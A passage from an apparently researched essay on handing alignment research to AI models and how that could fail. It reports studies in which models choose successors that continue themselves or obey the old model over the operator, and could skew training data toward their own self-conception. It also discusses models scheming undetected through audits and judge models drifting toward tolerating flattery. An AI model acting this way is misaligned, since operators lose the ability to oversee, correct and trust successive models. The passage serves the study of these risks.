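This experiment comes closer than any other in the two studies to a model aligning its successor, and the result is encouraging. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also worked directly towards a higher score on the audits that produced the 65%, whereas the main experiments used the audits as an independent test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Pachocki expects good values to fail.

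### Leike's plan

Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, wants to use models in this way to solve the whole alignment problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it more than themselves to do that research. People can check such a model because it works at their level in a field they know. It would then work on aligning the next model, so people would not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike reasons that if people could eventually have solved the problem, a model with the same ability can solve it too.

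His confidence came partly from progress during 2025. Claude had taken over writing most research code and reading most transcripts. Anthropic's models also behaved much better in automated audits by the end of the year, often after simple changes to the training data. Later events weakened the evidence from audits, since those done before the release of Claude Mythos 5 did not reveal how readily it would attack real systems.

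Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress, without knowing why. He also warns that capabilities could advance too fast for alignment research to keep up.

### How honest research could give the wrong answer

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how a plan like this could fail even if every model is trying to help. In the paper's version of the plan, copies of Agent N work with people to study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

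Some parts of such an assessment are easy to check, such as whether a program runs. The rest requires judgement, and on some questions human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, people cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to test it in safer situations and judge how well the results predict its behaviour in a dangerous one. An agent that learned from human verdicts on such questions will repeat the mistakes in those verdicts.

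The assessment also has to combine many results that depend on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and all based on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model seems equally likely to be scheming or not before the research, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, ten such results multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same results as one that is not scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory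 would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as naming a file in a scheming test so that the model can work out what the test is for. Agents will produce far more research than people can read, and copies of one model will tend to make the same errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose a wrong conclusion, but a developer might discover a mistake in this research only after deploying a dangerous model.

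### What Leike can reply

Leike's plan already addresses some of this, because people could read the agents' work, at least at first. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in the early stages people would still make most of the important judgements. As a practical aid, Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and had another model check the description against the code. Readable work is therefore a good safeguard for the first handover, but it becomes less useful as the agents start to propose their own concepts and measures. A mistake in the first assessment could also affect every later one.

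Leike also suggests that models could repeat the most interesting experiments many times. That would catch lucky results and many programming errors, but copies of a model that share a false assumption would confirm it every time. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* made this point, arguing that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Models from several developers would help more than extra copies, although Goel and colleagues found that different developers' models make more similar errors as they improve.

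His best reply is that researchers can turn many alignment problems into measurable ones, as they have done with PGR and automated audits. The August study supports him for faults that people already know how to test. Chen and colleagues chose those faults partly because of the Security Institute's argument, so that they could use a benchmark to check whether a repair worked. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover everything that matters, and Bowkis and colleagues think people and models will get judgements like this wrong.

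*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that AI can help with the many experiments alignment still needs but will be no "magic bullet", and that developers cannot wait for AI to solve the problem while they use it for increasingly important work. It also considers models' ability to monitor one another very good news, though this depends on scheming remaining rare.

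Even if Leike is right, alignment research could take too long. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so research on them would be much slower. Researchers can measure gains in capability more quickly. Restricting one model may not gain much time. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power those models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

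Experiments could test parts of this dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with its own agents. Researchers could also give agents the early records of a finished project that was not in their training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions.

### What models choose for a successor

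Leike's plan also assumes that a model will build the successor its developers asked for. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether this depends on how the model identifies itself. They trained copies of five open models on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues in which the model identified itself with one of five things: its weights, the running program, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements.

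The researchers then described a scenario where the model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent system that obeyed the old model over the operator, or as one that followed the operator. In a separate scenario, the model controlled a training dataset with equal shares of examples for six self-conceptions, and could raise one share to half of the dataset.

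| What the model identifies with | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model first | Successor follows the operator | Model raises the share of its own self-conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no extra training | 4% | 0% | 96% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running program | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
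| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

A successor has new weights and runs as a new program, but it can share its predecessor's family, goal or preferences. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences left decisions about the successor to the operator less than half the time. This is worrying because developers might describe a model in these terms without intending to affect how it treats its successor.

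In a third scenario, each model was the last holder of whatever it identified with. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences passed it on in 94% to 98% of answers. The extra training did not create this tendency, because the original models, before that training, also passed on their preferences in 98% of answers. The tendency would preserve bad preferences as reliably as good ones.

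The models answered multiple-choice questions about invented situations and could not act on their answers. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they cannot tell how much the results vary between training runs. The dataset scenario is nevertheless close to real work, because Sonnet 5 could shape Opus 4.8 only through training data. If a model in that position favoured examples that made its successor more like itself, audits for ten known faults might not reveal it.

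### Measuring drift from the first model

Changes too small to matter in one generation can add up over many. Suppose a developer tests every model on the same 1,000 scenarios and accepts a successor if it behaves worse than its predecessor on no more than 20. Each of ten successors gets worse on a different 15 scenarios and improves on none, so all ten pass. The tenth successor behaves worse than the first model on 150 scenarios. If the developer also compared each successor with the first model, using the same limit, the second successor would fail because it behaves worse on 30 scenarios.

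Small changes are less dangerous if they point in random directions, because many cancel out. After 16 equal steps in random directions, a model is typically about four steps from where it started (the square root of 16). If every step goes the same way, it is 16 steps away. A comparison with the previous model shows one step in both cases. Steps are likely to go the same way when every generation trains under the same flawed reward or learns from the same biased judge.

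An average can also hide rising drift on individual tasks. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly revise its answers to 189 tasks, and tracked drift in their meaning, wording, structure and statistical patterns. Average drift stayed below the alarm level, but drift rose over time on 68 tasks and was flat or falling on the other 121. The model revised answers rather than building a successor, so the experiment does not estimate drift between model generations.

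The judge also has to stay the same. If every model judges its own successor, a judge that has grown more tolerant of flattery will approve a successor that flatters more, and the recorded score may not change. Chen and colleagues used one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to conduct and score their main audits, which makes the scores comparable. But over many generations, a fixed judge would fall far behind the models it judges and could miss new kinds of misbehaviour. A developer would need the old judge to measure drift and a newer one to look for faults the old one cannot recognise.

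Old tests also become less useful because they are too easy for more capable models. The developer can replace them gradually and run the old and new versions on the same model for at least one generation, so that their scores can be compared.

A later model can also differ from the first without being worse, because correcting the first model's faults counts as drift. Someone has to decide which changes were intended, and by the tenth generation that person may have little evidence except the models' own explanations.
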